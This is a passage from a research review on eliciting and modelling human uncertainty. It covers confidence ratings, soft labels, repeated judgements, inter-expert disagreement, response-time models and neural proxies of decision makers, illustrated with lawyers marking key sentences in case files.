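If the signal is 2 units from the threshold and the person estimates its variation as 1, dividing the distance by the variation gives 2. If they estimate the variation as 4, the same signal gives 0.5, and they should feel much less sure. The person reports high confidence when the result exceeds a second threshold, their own standard for saying "sure".

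The person does not know exactly how much the signal varies, so their estimate of that variation also fluctuates. Boundy-Singer and colleagues call the size of this fluctuation "meta-uncertainty". The lower it is, the better a person can tell their reliable decisions from their unreliable ones. When it is high, they say "sure" too often on difficult cases and too rarely on easy ones, which would produce a pattern much like the hard–easy effect.

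Nineteen people judged whether tilted visual patterns belonged to category A or B and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The patterns varied in tilt and contrast, and the categories overlapped, so some errors were unavoidable. Confidence was lowest where a person's choices split evenly between A and B, and it rose as the choices became more consistent. The full model fitted the data from all 19 people better than a version without the division, and better than one in which people knew the variation exactly.

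Adler and Ma (2018) found in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* that people take the quality of what they see into account when they rate their confidence, but that simple rules of thumb described the ratings better than a correct calculation of the probability of being right.

Meta-uncertainty seems fairly stable within a person. When 14 people repeated a task after about a month, the two estimates of their meta-uncertainty correlated at 0.78. Among 20 people who judged both the average tilt of a series of patterns and the average of a series of numbers, estimates from the two tasks correlated at 0.64. Meta-uncertainty is also largely separate from how generously someone uses the rating scale. Boundy-Singer and colleagues converted the same six-point ratings into a generous and a strict four-point version, and the estimates from the two versions correlated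 at 0.84.

The model also predicts that judging one's own reliability gets harder when a task mixes more levels of difficulty. The results of six experiments, with 160 people and 243,000 decisions in total, fit this prediction. A lawyer's file mixes clear sentences with obscure ones, so people may find it hard to rate their confidence in decisions about it.

Boundy-Singer and colleagues argue that when people rate their confidence, they are in effect judging how likely they would be to make the same choice again. When a person has no bias between two options, this is as good as judging how likely they are to be right. But in earlier experiments that biased people's choices, average confidence tracked consistency rather than accuracy. Ratings from someone like Ahn, who consistently applies a wrong rule, would therefore not reveal the error.

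*Confidence Leak* (2015) reports that people's confidence in one judgment carries over into the next, even when one judgment is about the identity of letters and the other is about their colour. A lawyer's confidence rating for one sentence may therefore depend partly on how easy the previous sentence was to judge.

### What soft labels add to training

Another way to test reported uncertainty is to check whether models learn more from it than from plain answers. In an early attempt in 2022, Collins and colleagues used 1,000 images, most of them chosen because people in the earlier project had disagreed about them. Across the images, the spread of the new soft labels correlated at 0.60 with the spread of the earlier votes. They then trained models and measured their error in predicting the earlier votes on new images. The error was 2.03 for models trained on ordinary hard labels, 1.33 for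 those trained on the earlier votes, and 1.37 for those trained on the new soft labels.

This left open why soft labels help. Asking several people about an image can also correct a wrong label, and a model would benefit from that even if nobody recorded any doubt. In 2026, Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of recording doubt. They collected yes, no or unsure answers from 480 people, about 6 per image, for two sets of digits. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits labelled with what the writer intended. The other contained ambiguous digits that a program made by blending two digits, and its labels came from an existing model.

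They trained models on the original labels, on the majority of the new answers, and on soft labels from the same answers. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of recording people's doubt, since both have the same most likely digit. The results below are for the most capable of three small models, on images people disagreed about. "Distance" is how far the model's probabilities are from the people's, where 0 is a perfect match.

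| Labels used in training | Handwritten: accuracy | Handwritten: distance | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or synthetic | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Majority of new answers | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points over majority labels and cut the distance by about half or more. Counting an "unsure" as a full "yes" instead of half a "yes" made little difference. The synthetic labels matched people poorly. For about a third of the ambiguous images, the digit most people chose was not the one in the synthetic label. Models trained on those labels were barely less confident on images that people were unsure about.

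The test somewhat favours human labels, because "accuracy" in the table means agreement with the new annotators' most common answer. For the handwritten digits, the models' answers can also be checked against the digit the writer intended. By that measure, the model trained on soft labels was right on 73.7% of the disputed images and the model trained on the original labels on 72.5%, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on soft labels learns where people hesitate, but much weaker evidence that it gets more answers right. Pavlovic and colleagues also caution that their results come from simple digits and small models and may not carry over to medical images or language.

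Many soft labels contain no self-reports. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) improved uncertainty estimates by 7% to 50% over the next best method on four medical tasks. They describe their labels as capturing expert confidence, but they made the labels by combining several experts' answers, so the labels measure disagreement between experts rather than how sure each one felt.

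### Is the brain too random to ask?

Huang and colleagues reject soft labels and intervals for legal case matching. They say these methods are often unreliable because there is a lot of randomness in how the human brain expresses uncertainty. They cite two studies, but neither tested whether people's reports are reliable.

*Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011) reports recordings from the visual cortex of awake ferrets as they grew up. With age, activity without a stimulus came to resemble the activity that natural scenes produced. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes a theory and compares it with recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Neurons there respond differently each time the animal sees the same image, and the responses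 vary more when the image has low contrast and is harder to make out.

The theory gives little support to Huang and colleagues' conclusion. According to Orbán and colleagues, the variation is how the brain represents uncertainty. At each moment the neurons' activity stands for one possible interpretation of the image, and a wider spread of activity means more interpretations remain plausible. They treat activity about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples, so two seconds of looking would provide about 100. That is enough to estimate the spread fairly precisely, so randomness at this level would not prevent a person from giving a steady report. The theory is also only one of several, and Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) write in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* that how neurons represent uncertainty "is a topic of debate".

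Three years before Huang and colleagues, Cha and Lee made the same remark about stochasticity in almost the same words, citing both studies and two others. In the next sentence, they wrote that "humans are good at reporting the level of their confidence". They used the remark about stochasticity to justify modelling people as random samplers, and then asked physicians for confidence ratings. Huang and colleagues cite Cha and Lee's paper elsewhere in the same paragraph but not this point.

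Cha and Lee support the sentence only with an example, but experiments on people suggest the same thing. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) let observers choose the less uncertain of two noisy images before judging it. The observers' choices showed that they had a reliable sense of their own visual uncertainty. The month-long stability that Boundy-Singer and colleagues found would also be surprising if confidence reports were mostly random.

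People's confidence ratings separate their more consistent decisions from their less consistent ones, at least for patterns and numbers in a laboratory. This isn't enough to conclude that people are good at reporting how sure they are in general, and lawyers reading case files may do better or worse. The main problems with the ratings are also systematic. Averaging a lawyer's repeated ratings of the same sentence would reduce random error, but it wouldn't remove overconfidence or the confidence that comes from following a wrong rule.

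Huang and colleagues could have given better reasons for not asking lawyers how sure they are. Rating their confidence takes lawyers time, and correcting the ratings for overconfidence requires an answer key, which the system doesn't have.

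## Repeated answers, disagreement and response times

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt in people's behavior, which requires neither confidence ratings nor an answer key. They can show someone the same case twice, ask several people about one case, or time the answers.

### Showing someone the same case twice

Experts often change their answers when they judge the same case twice. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed two sets of medical images that experts had judged twice, months apart. In one, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms each, and the median radiologist changed 21% of their diagnoses. In the other, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine and typically changed 13%.

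Fingerprint examiners are somewhat more consistent. They compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decide that the two match, that they don't (an "exclusion"), or that the comparison is inconclusive. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

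A person who changes 10% of their answers might be slightly inconsistent on every case, or completely consistent on most cases and close to guessing on a few. Both studies suggest that consistency depends heavily on the case. Ulery and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated on particular pairs of prints, and that examiners were less consistent on comparisons they had called difficult. In Litvinova and colleagues' data, the rate of changed diagnoses varied much more between images than between experts. A lawyer's overall inconsistency rate would therefore be a poor guide to their consistency on a particular sentence.

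Litvinova and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. An expert notices an odd number of clues in a case, and each clue points to the right answer with probability p. The expert follows the majority of the clues. Months later, the same expert notices a fresh set of clues and may reach a different answer. If P is the chance of being right each time, the chance of changing the answer is

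2P(1 − P).

With five clues and p = 0.8, the expert is right 94% of the time and changes 11% of their answers. With p = 0.6, they are right 68% of the time and change 43%. If all experts notice clues in the same way, each expert will also tend to change their mind and feel unsure on cases that divide the group. The data showed this pattern, although the experts did not know how their colleagues had answered. Collecting one answer from each of several experts can therefore partly replace asking the same expert again.

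When people are retested, those who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. A long delay makes remembering less likely but gives them time to learn something new, so a changed answer may reflect better knowledge instead of doubt.

### Averaging a person's own guesses

When the answer is a number, a second guess can also improve accuracy. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a preregistered replication, describes the experiment that Vul and Pashler published in 2008. They asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. On average, the mean of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger for a group who guessed again three weeks later.

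Averaging helps only with errors that vary from one guess to the next. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated the number of objects in a large container. They divide the error of a guess into three parts: a bias that everyone shares, the person's own steady bias, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces their individual biases.

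In these competitions, individual biases varied about twice as much as the noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and individual biases have a variance of 2. Leaving aside the shared bias, the expected squared error is 3 for one guess, 2.5 for the average of two guesses by the same person, and 1.5 for the average of two people's guesses. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one person would reduce the expected squared error to 2.

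Delay helped here too. The average of two guesses had 16% to 18% less squared error than a single guess when people made both at once, and about 30% less when they made them more than five weeks apart. However, people chose their own timing, and van Dolder and van den Assem note that a preregistered replication had found no benefit from delay. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes continuing disputes over how to measure the effect and how robust it is.

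Practice can remove the benefit of averaging guesses. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (2021), Fiechter and Kornell had people estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people had become so skilled that their guesses were much more accurate and varied too little for averaging to help.

Yes-or-no answers have no useful average. When an expert gives two conflicting diagnoses and nothing better is available, Litvinova and colleagues recommend following the one the expert felt more confident about.

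### Disagreement between people

CIFAR-10H is the best-known dataset of disagreement in image labelling, and is the "earlier project" that Collins and colleagues compared their soft labels with. To build it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories.

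They then trained eight kinds of model on the share of votes for each category and compared them with models trained on a single label per photograph. Using the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs similar to those in training, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on very different ones. The models trained on votes were also much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

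Most new cases arrive without dozens of opinions, so other researchers have tried to predict disagreement from the case itself. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues tried to identify patients who would benefit from a second doctor. Their main measure is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the tally differ:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared shares).

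If 50% of doctors give one grade, 30% a second and 20% a third, the disagreement is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

The doctors graded photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. On more than 20% of the photographs, they disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist. Raghu and colleagues compared two ways of predicting disagreement: training a model to predict the doctors' grades and then calculating the disagreement from its probabilities, or training a model to predict the disagreement directly.

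The direct method worked better. It ranked a high-disagreement photograph above a low-disagreement one 78.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the indirect method and 76.6% for an improved version of it. The direct method has an advantage because the doctors had information the model lacked, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have similar photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to refer one and no doctor to refer the other. A model trained to predict referrals from the photographs gives each patient a 50% chance of referral, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. A model trained on disagreement learns to predict that doctors will agree about such patients.

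Disagreement between people is different from inconsistency within one person, and a single round of answers cannot separate the two. Suppose that in one large law office, 60% of the lawyers always mark a certain sentence as key and the rest never do, while in another, every lawyer marks it as key on 60% of occasions. In either office, two lawyers chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time. On a second reading, nobody in the first office would change their mark, while lawyers in the second would change theirs 48% of the time.

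Disagreement also affects what an accuracy score means when the answer key is a majority vote. Elangovan and colleagues model another expert as someone who follows the majority as often as the original experts did. If the original experts split 60 to 40 on every case, this expert would score 60% on average and have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the key on at least 80 of 100 cases. A low score may therefore reflect the cases rather than the expert's skill.

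The same effect can make a model look as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with four recent models at spotting support devices, such as tubes, in chest X-rays. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed devices and false reports. Where the answer key was nearly unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98, over 0.22 more than the two models for which the paper gives the gap. Where the key came from a three-to-two split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76.

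### What pairs of answers can separate

A model's prediction of experts' answers may be uncertain either because the experts vary in their answers or because the model can't distinguish between cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with X-rays of injured bones. A model gives many scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Each scan may be ambiguous, so that any doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. The model could also give this prediction if half of the injuries clearly needed a cast and half clearly didn't, but it couldn't distinguish between them.

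When each scan has only one doctor's answer, half the answers are yes and half are no in both situations, but a second independent answer per scan makes the difference easy to see.

| Two doctors' answers | Every scan is ambiguous | Every scan is clear, but the model can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 25% | 0% |
| No, yes | 25% | 0% |
| No, no | 25% | 50% |

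Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question and let it see one answer before predicting the other. A student who knows the material gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper, and a model that already knows how people's answers are distributed gains nothing from seeing one of them. Its ignorance about an answer y is

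(probability of y) × (probability of y after seeing someone give y − probability of y).

In the X-ray example, the model starts with a 50% probability of "yes". If every scan is ambiguous, one doctor's "yes" leaves that probability at 50%, and the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If every scan is clear, one "yes" raises the probability to 100%, and the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a model that is calibrated on pairs, the result equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true share of people who would give that answer.

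They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, where about 50 votes per photograph gave a good estimate of the true share of people who would choose each label. They made a harder version by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each photograph. One comparison was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models.

| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Harder version: estimated | Harder version: actual |
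|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The two methods predicted people's votes about equally well, but only the method trained on pairs gave a good estimate of its own error. The ensemble's estimate did not change on the harder task. This is strong evidence against measuring epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among models, as the entropy decomposition does.

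*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on one answer per case can learn only the total uncertainty unless researchers add assumptions about the data. According to Ahdritz and colleagues, two answers per case are enough to split the total when uncertainty is measured by variance, but splitting entropy generally takes more. They also point out that some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient's health, occur only once.

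The second answer can come from the same person. *Collision Probability Matching Loss for Disentangling Epistemic Uncertainty from Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Narimatsu, Ozawa and Kumano, 2023) uses repeated judgments of the emotion in a face. How often a person repeats their answer limits how well a model can predict them. Suppose a lawyer gives the same mark 80% of the time when asked again. If the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident, as the paper defines this, the average probability it gives to the lawyer's actual mark cannot exceed 80%. If that average is 70%, the 10-point gap measures what the model has failed to learn about the lawyer.

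In all of these methods, "ignorance" means uncertainty in the model that predicts the answers, not a lack of knowledge in the people answering. A doctor's lack of knowledge can count as real variation if it makes their answers vary. The methods also assume that the two answers are independent once the case is fixed. If a lawyer remembers their first mark and repeats it, the two answers will match even if the lawyer was guessing, and the method will attribute the lawyer's doubt to the model.

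### Response times

Software can also record how long a decision takes, without any extra effort from the person. The usual way to interpret this time is the drift-diffusion model, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. It treats a decision between two options as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and changes at random from moment to moment, but on average it moves towards one option at a steady rate v, called the drift. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, which is +a for one option and −a for the other.

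If the random changes have a variance of 1 per second and the evidence favours the right answer, the chance of being right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

The mean decision time follows from P. The total ends at +a with probability P and at −a with probability 1 − P, so on average it ends at a(2P − 1). Since it moves by v per second on average, the mean decision time is a(2P − 1)/v. Reading the question and pressing the key also take time, called non-decision time, so

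mean response time = a(2P − 1)/v + non-decision time.

The next table applies these formulas to a lawyer who marks short sentences as key or not key. The settings are invented.

| Situation | Drift v | Threshold a | Non-decision time | Chance of being right | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sentence | 1 | 2 | 0.5 s | 98% | 2.4 s |
| Obscure sentence | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 s | 73% | 4.2 s |
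| Clear sentence, cautious lawyer | 1 | 3.7 | 0.5 s | over 99.9% | 4.2 s |
| Clear sentence, interrupted lawyer | 1 | 2 | 2.3 s | 98% | 4.2 s |

For the obscure sentence, the decision time a(2P − 1)/v is 2 × 0.46/0.25, or 3.7 seconds, and adding the non-decision time gives a response time of 4.2 seconds. The weak evidence makes the lawyer slower and less accurate. But a lawyer can be just as slow on a clear sentence because they demand more evidence before answering, which makes them more accurate than usual, or because they glance at their phone for 1.8 seconds.

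A slow answer is still informative if the lawyer's caution and attention stay the same. Suppose half the sentences are clear and half are obscure, as in the first two rows. In the model, an answer after 1.5 seconds has about a 90% chance of being right, and one after 6.5 seconds about 77%. The difference arises entirely because slow answers are more likely to come from obscure sentences. In this simple version of the model, slow answers to any one sentence are right as often as quick ones.

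Asking the same question again can help separate doubt from caution. The lawyer in the table would change their mark on the obscure sentence about 39% of the time, but the cautious lawyer would almost never change theirs on the clear one. Response times are harder still to interpret in real case files, because long sentences take longer to read whether or not they are hard to judge.

### Learning preferences from choices and times

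Most recent work on response times concerns preferences, such as which of two chatbot replies someone likes better. The drift, v, then represents how much more the person likes one option than the other. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the thresholds at +1 and −1, so the chance of choosing the preferred option is 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for learning from comparisons, and it doesn't use response times.

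Response times help most when preferences are strong. With these thresholds, someone with a drift of 3 chooses the preferred option 99.8% of the time, and someone with a drift of 4 does so 99.97% of the time. A hundred choices would probably look the same for both people, but their mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.25 seconds, a difference that could show up in a hundred timed choices.

If researchers record a choice as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a, which is the drift when the threshold is 1. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its method on this ratio and proves that, under the drift-diffusion model, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations.

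*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a few examples of a person's choices are not enough for a system to adapt to every new kind of person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. There is also some evidence from real choices. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to learn how strong preferences are, cites earlier work in which response times improved predictions of choices that the researchers had not used for fitting.

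These gains depend on separating strength of preference from caution and distraction. In the table above, the ratio is 0.50 for the clear sentence but 0.27 for the cautious lawyer. It is 0.26 for the interrupted lawyer if the researcher subtracts only the usual half second of non-decision time. A researcher who assumed the same threshold and non-decision time in all three cases would estimate the evidence in the last two at about half its true strength. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes a similar assumption by fixing the thresholds at the same values for everyone. This assumption is more plausible for one person working steadily through similar questions than for a group of lawyers in a busy office.

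### When everyone is wrong together

None of these signals reveals a false belief that everyone shares. Litvinova and colleagues call a case "wicked" if its clues tend to point to the wrong answer. If each of five clues had a 20% chance of pointing to the right answer, experts would be wrong 94% of the time but would change only 11% of their answers when asked again, the same share as if each clue had an 80% chance of being right. In the mammogram data, when experts mostly agreed, they were also more consistent and more confident, whether the majority was right or wrong. The spine images had too few wicked cases for a firm conclusion. Following the more confident of two conflicting diagnoses lowers accuracy on wicked cases.

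Response times have the same weakness. With the settings for the clear sentence, a lawyer like Ahn, whose wrong rule strongly favors the wrong answer, would be wrong 98% of the time and still answer in 2.4 seconds. Pairs of answers don't help either, because the "truth" in Johnson and colleagues' method is how people answer. If every doctor misreads a certain kind of scan in the same way, their answers always match, and the method would find no uncertainty in a model that predicts the mistake perfectly.

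A larger crowd does not solve the problem. In the casino's 2015 competition, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged 407,622 guesses on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of very high guesses, but the result was still 86% too high.

### Cases without one right answer

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Whether two fingerprints come from the same finger has a correct answer, which Ulery and colleagues knew. But an examiner must also decide whether a smudged print has enough detail to support a conclusion, and Ulery and colleagues write that there is no absolute criterion for this. Most of the variation they found, both within and between examiners, was about whether the detail was sufficient. An examiner who changes "match" to "inconclusive" has been inconsistent, but has not necessarily made an error either time. The best standard Ulery and colleagues could offer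 was whether other examiners would make the same decision.

Some legal questions are probably similar. Whether an identity card is forged has a right answer, but whether someone took "reasonable" care may not, even for lawyers who know all the facts and the law. If 60% of them say yes and 40% say no, a lawyer who says no disagrees with most colleagues but doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being wrong.

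Discussion can sometimes show whether a disagreement would disappear with more thought or information. Raghu and colleagues describe an eye photograph that doctors had given a wide range of grades. After discussing it, the doctors agreed that it showed no damage from diabetes. This suggests that the original spread was not just a permanent difference of opinion, though it doesn't prove that the doctors were right. If lawyers still disagree about a question after reading the same material and hearing each other's arguments, it is more plausible that the question has no single answer.

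For a question of that kind, researchers can still estimate how often a lawyer would change their mark or how often a colleague would disagree. Error probability is harder to define, because anyone who uses a confusion matrix must first choose what counts as true, and the same lawyer's error rate can change with that choice. They might choose the majority view, for example, or an appeal court's ruling.

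## Models trained to imitate the decision maker

A researcher who wants to ask a lawyer about the same sentence twice must wait weeks or months for the lawyer to forget the first answer, but can query a program that imitates the lawyer as often as needed. Several groups have therefore trained models on people's past answers to predict what those people would decide in new cases. If the predictions for a case are spread over several answers, researchers take this as a sign that the person would be unsure. However, some of the uncertainty may come from the model rather than the person, as in the earlier example of scans and casts.

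### The proxy ensemble network

Cha and Lee designed the proxy ensemble network to separate these two sources of doubt. It consists of five neural networks that stand in for one person, in their study a physician reading chest X-rays. The method has five steps:

1. The physician sees each training image once, chooses between two diagnoses and rates their confidence. The program turns the rating, c, into probabilities with the formula described earlier, 1/2 + c/2.
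2. The program divides the training images into five parts and trains five networks to reproduce the physician's probabilities. Each network learns from a different four of the parts, and the program uses the remaining part to check its progress.
3. For a new image, the program averages the five networks' probabilities and predicts the more probable diagnosis.
4. It splits the entropy of this average, H, in the same way as for repeated answers. The remainder, U, grows as the networks disagree more.
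5. It predicts that the entropy of the physician's own answer will fall between two limits.

The limits are

lower limit = H − 4√U − (0.12 − U)

upper limit = H − √U + (0.12 − U).

Cha and Lee reason that H includes both the physician's doubt and the networks' own uncertainty, so they subtract an amount that depends on U. They set the numbers 4, 1 and 0.12 empirically rather than deriving them from this argument, and in their simulations they used 0.20 in place of 0.12.

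The table applies the formula to two invented images.

| Networks' probabilities for "abnormal" | H | U | Predicted entropy | Confidence ratings in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.84 | 46% to 71% |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.53 | 76% to 100% |

Both images have an average probability of 80%, which corresponds to a confidence rating of 60%. The predicted range includes that rating when the networks agree, but when they disagree, the formula subtracts so much that the whole range moves towards certainty. The rating of a physician who felt 60% sure would then fall outside it.

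### The physician study

Cha and Lee tested the method on 64 licensed physicians, using two sets of 270 X-rays. In one set the physicians judged whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal, and in the other whether it showed edema (excess fluid in the lungs) or pneumonia. Each image stayed on the screen for five seconds. Each set had 220 images for training the networks, shown once, and 50 for testing them, shown four times on different days. Each physician gave 840 answers across the two sets.

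The table shows averages over the physicians, including a version in which Cha and Lee removed one layer from each network.

| Result | Normal or abnormal | Edema or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uncertainty fell inside the predicted range | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Share of the entropy scale inside the predicted range but outside the physician's reports | 50.4% | 46.6% |
| Networks predicted the physician's diagnosis | 70.6% | 64.6% |
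| One layer fewer: reported uncertainty inside the range | 32.8% | 51.0% |
| One layer fewer: networks predicted the diagnosis | 68.2% | 65.0% |

The predicted ranges captured three-quarters of the reports, but they were so wide that they ruled out very little. For a typical image, about half of the entropy scale lay inside the predicted range but outside anything the physician had reported. A range from 0.5 to 1, for example, would include every confidence rating from 0 to 78%.

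Part of the excess comes from the test itself. With only four answers per image, a physician reveals only some of the confidence levels they might report, and Cha and Lee attribute the poor figure to this. Showing each image more times would probably improve the figure. But Cha and Lee also needed a simpler forecast for comparison, such as the range of ratings each physician had used during training, and they report none for the physicians.

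The smaller networks predicted the physicians' diagnoses about as well as the original networks did, but their ranges contained far fewer of the reports. Two imitations can therefore match a person's decisions equally well but give very different estimates of the person's uncertainty, and someone who had only the decisions could not tell which estimate was more accurate.

In simulations, Cha and Lee replaced the physician with another neural network and drew 1,000 random answers per image around its predictions. On X-rays, the predicted ranges captured 80.2% and 75.8% of these answers, and only about 20% of the scale was excess. When Cha and Lee gave every image the average disagreement instead of its own, the ranges captured 70.6% and 60.7%, so disagreement among the networks contained some information about individual images. This test was easier, though, because the simulated physician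 had the same architecture as the networks imitating it.

Even a perfect proxy would estimate only how confident the physician feels, because the networks learn to reproduce what the physician reports. If a physician confidently mistakes edema for pneumonia, a good proxy will make the same mistake with the same confidence.

### From a network's output to a confidence rating

Cha and Lee use entropy to measure how unsure a physician feels. This works well with two options, because entropy always falls as the gap between the two probabilities grows, but it can be misleading with more. Suppose a model that imitates a lawyer gives ELAM's four labels probabilities of 48%, 48%, 2% and 2% for one sentence, and 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% for another. The entropy is 1.24 bits for the first sentence and 1.71 bits for the second. By this measure, the lawyer should feel less sure about the second sentence,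 even though it has one clear favourite while the first has two labels tied for the lead.

*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested which calculation comes closest to the confidence people report. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of RTNet, a network that processes the same image repeatedly, with slightly different internal weights each time. RTNet adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold, much like the drift-diffusion model.

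The gap in evidence between the two leading digits fitted people's confidence ratings best of the seven formulas. Entropy fitted clearly worse, and the probability of the chosen digit fitted worst. A model that imitates a lawyer choosing among four labels should therefore probably use the gap in evidence between the top two labels to predict how sure the lawyer feels. However, reading a case file may differ from recognising a digit, and Shekhar and colleagues still needed each person's ratings to set the cut-offs between confidence levels 1, 2, 3 and 4.

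### Starting from a theory

A proxy that needs 220 rated images from one person uses a lot of human data. One way to need less is to start with a psychological theory. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) does this for choices between gambles, such as getting $0 for certain or taking an even chance of winning or losing $100. It starts with BEAST, a theory in which people's choices depend on a gamble's average payoff and on several habits of thought, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely.

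Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to predict the share of people who would choose each option in about 100,000 new problems, which no human had to answer. They trained a neural network to copy these predictions, then trained it further on a small set of real choices. They call the result of the first stage a "cognitive model prior" because the network starts with BEAST's predictions and the second stage adjusts them using human data.

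On the problems from a 2015 prediction competition, the finished network's typical error was about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for BEAST alone and about 27 for a neural network trained only on the human data. (These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) Bourgin and colleagues then collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems to test whether the advantage held with more data. With 1% of the training problems, about 100, the typical error was 13 points with the theory and 20 without it. With all the training problems, it was 9.7 points with or without the theory.

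So a theory can replace a lot of human data when data are scarce. But legal case matching has no obvious counterpart to BEAST. Someone would first have to write a theory that predicts which sentences lawyers consider important.

The network also predicts what share of a group will choose an option. Bourgin and colleagues intended this figure to cover variation within and between people, so it does not estimate any one person's uncertainty.

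### Simulators trained on thousands of people

Newer simulators learn from other people's decisions on a much larger scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training a language model, Llama 3.1, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each training text describes one person's session, including the instructions and every choice the person made. Centaur learns to predict each choice from what came before, so it can adapt to a new participant during a session.

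Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the actual choices of people who were not in its training data, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. These figures are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

The spread of Centaur's predictions was also somewhat related to how long people took to respond. Binz and colleagues used the entropy of the predictions in a statistical model of nearly 4 million response times. The statistical model explained 87% of the variation with Centaur's entropy and 75% with Llama's. Both figures include its allowance for differences between groups in the data, such as generally slow participants, so entropy alone explains less. The 12-point gap is therefore better evidence than the 87% figure that Centaur's uncertainty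 follows people's.

A model's size matters little for familiar tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on the same data and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. They suggest that the models are close to a "noise ceiling", the best accuracy possible given the randomness in people's answers. If so, most of the uncertainty left in the predictions would come from that randomness rather than from the models.

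This reading depends on the models using the same information as the participants. Some critics found that Centaur stayed fairly accurate without the task instructions, or with little more than the list of earlier choices, which suggested it was exploiting patterns in those choices. Oh and Gobet replaced what people saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain their performance.

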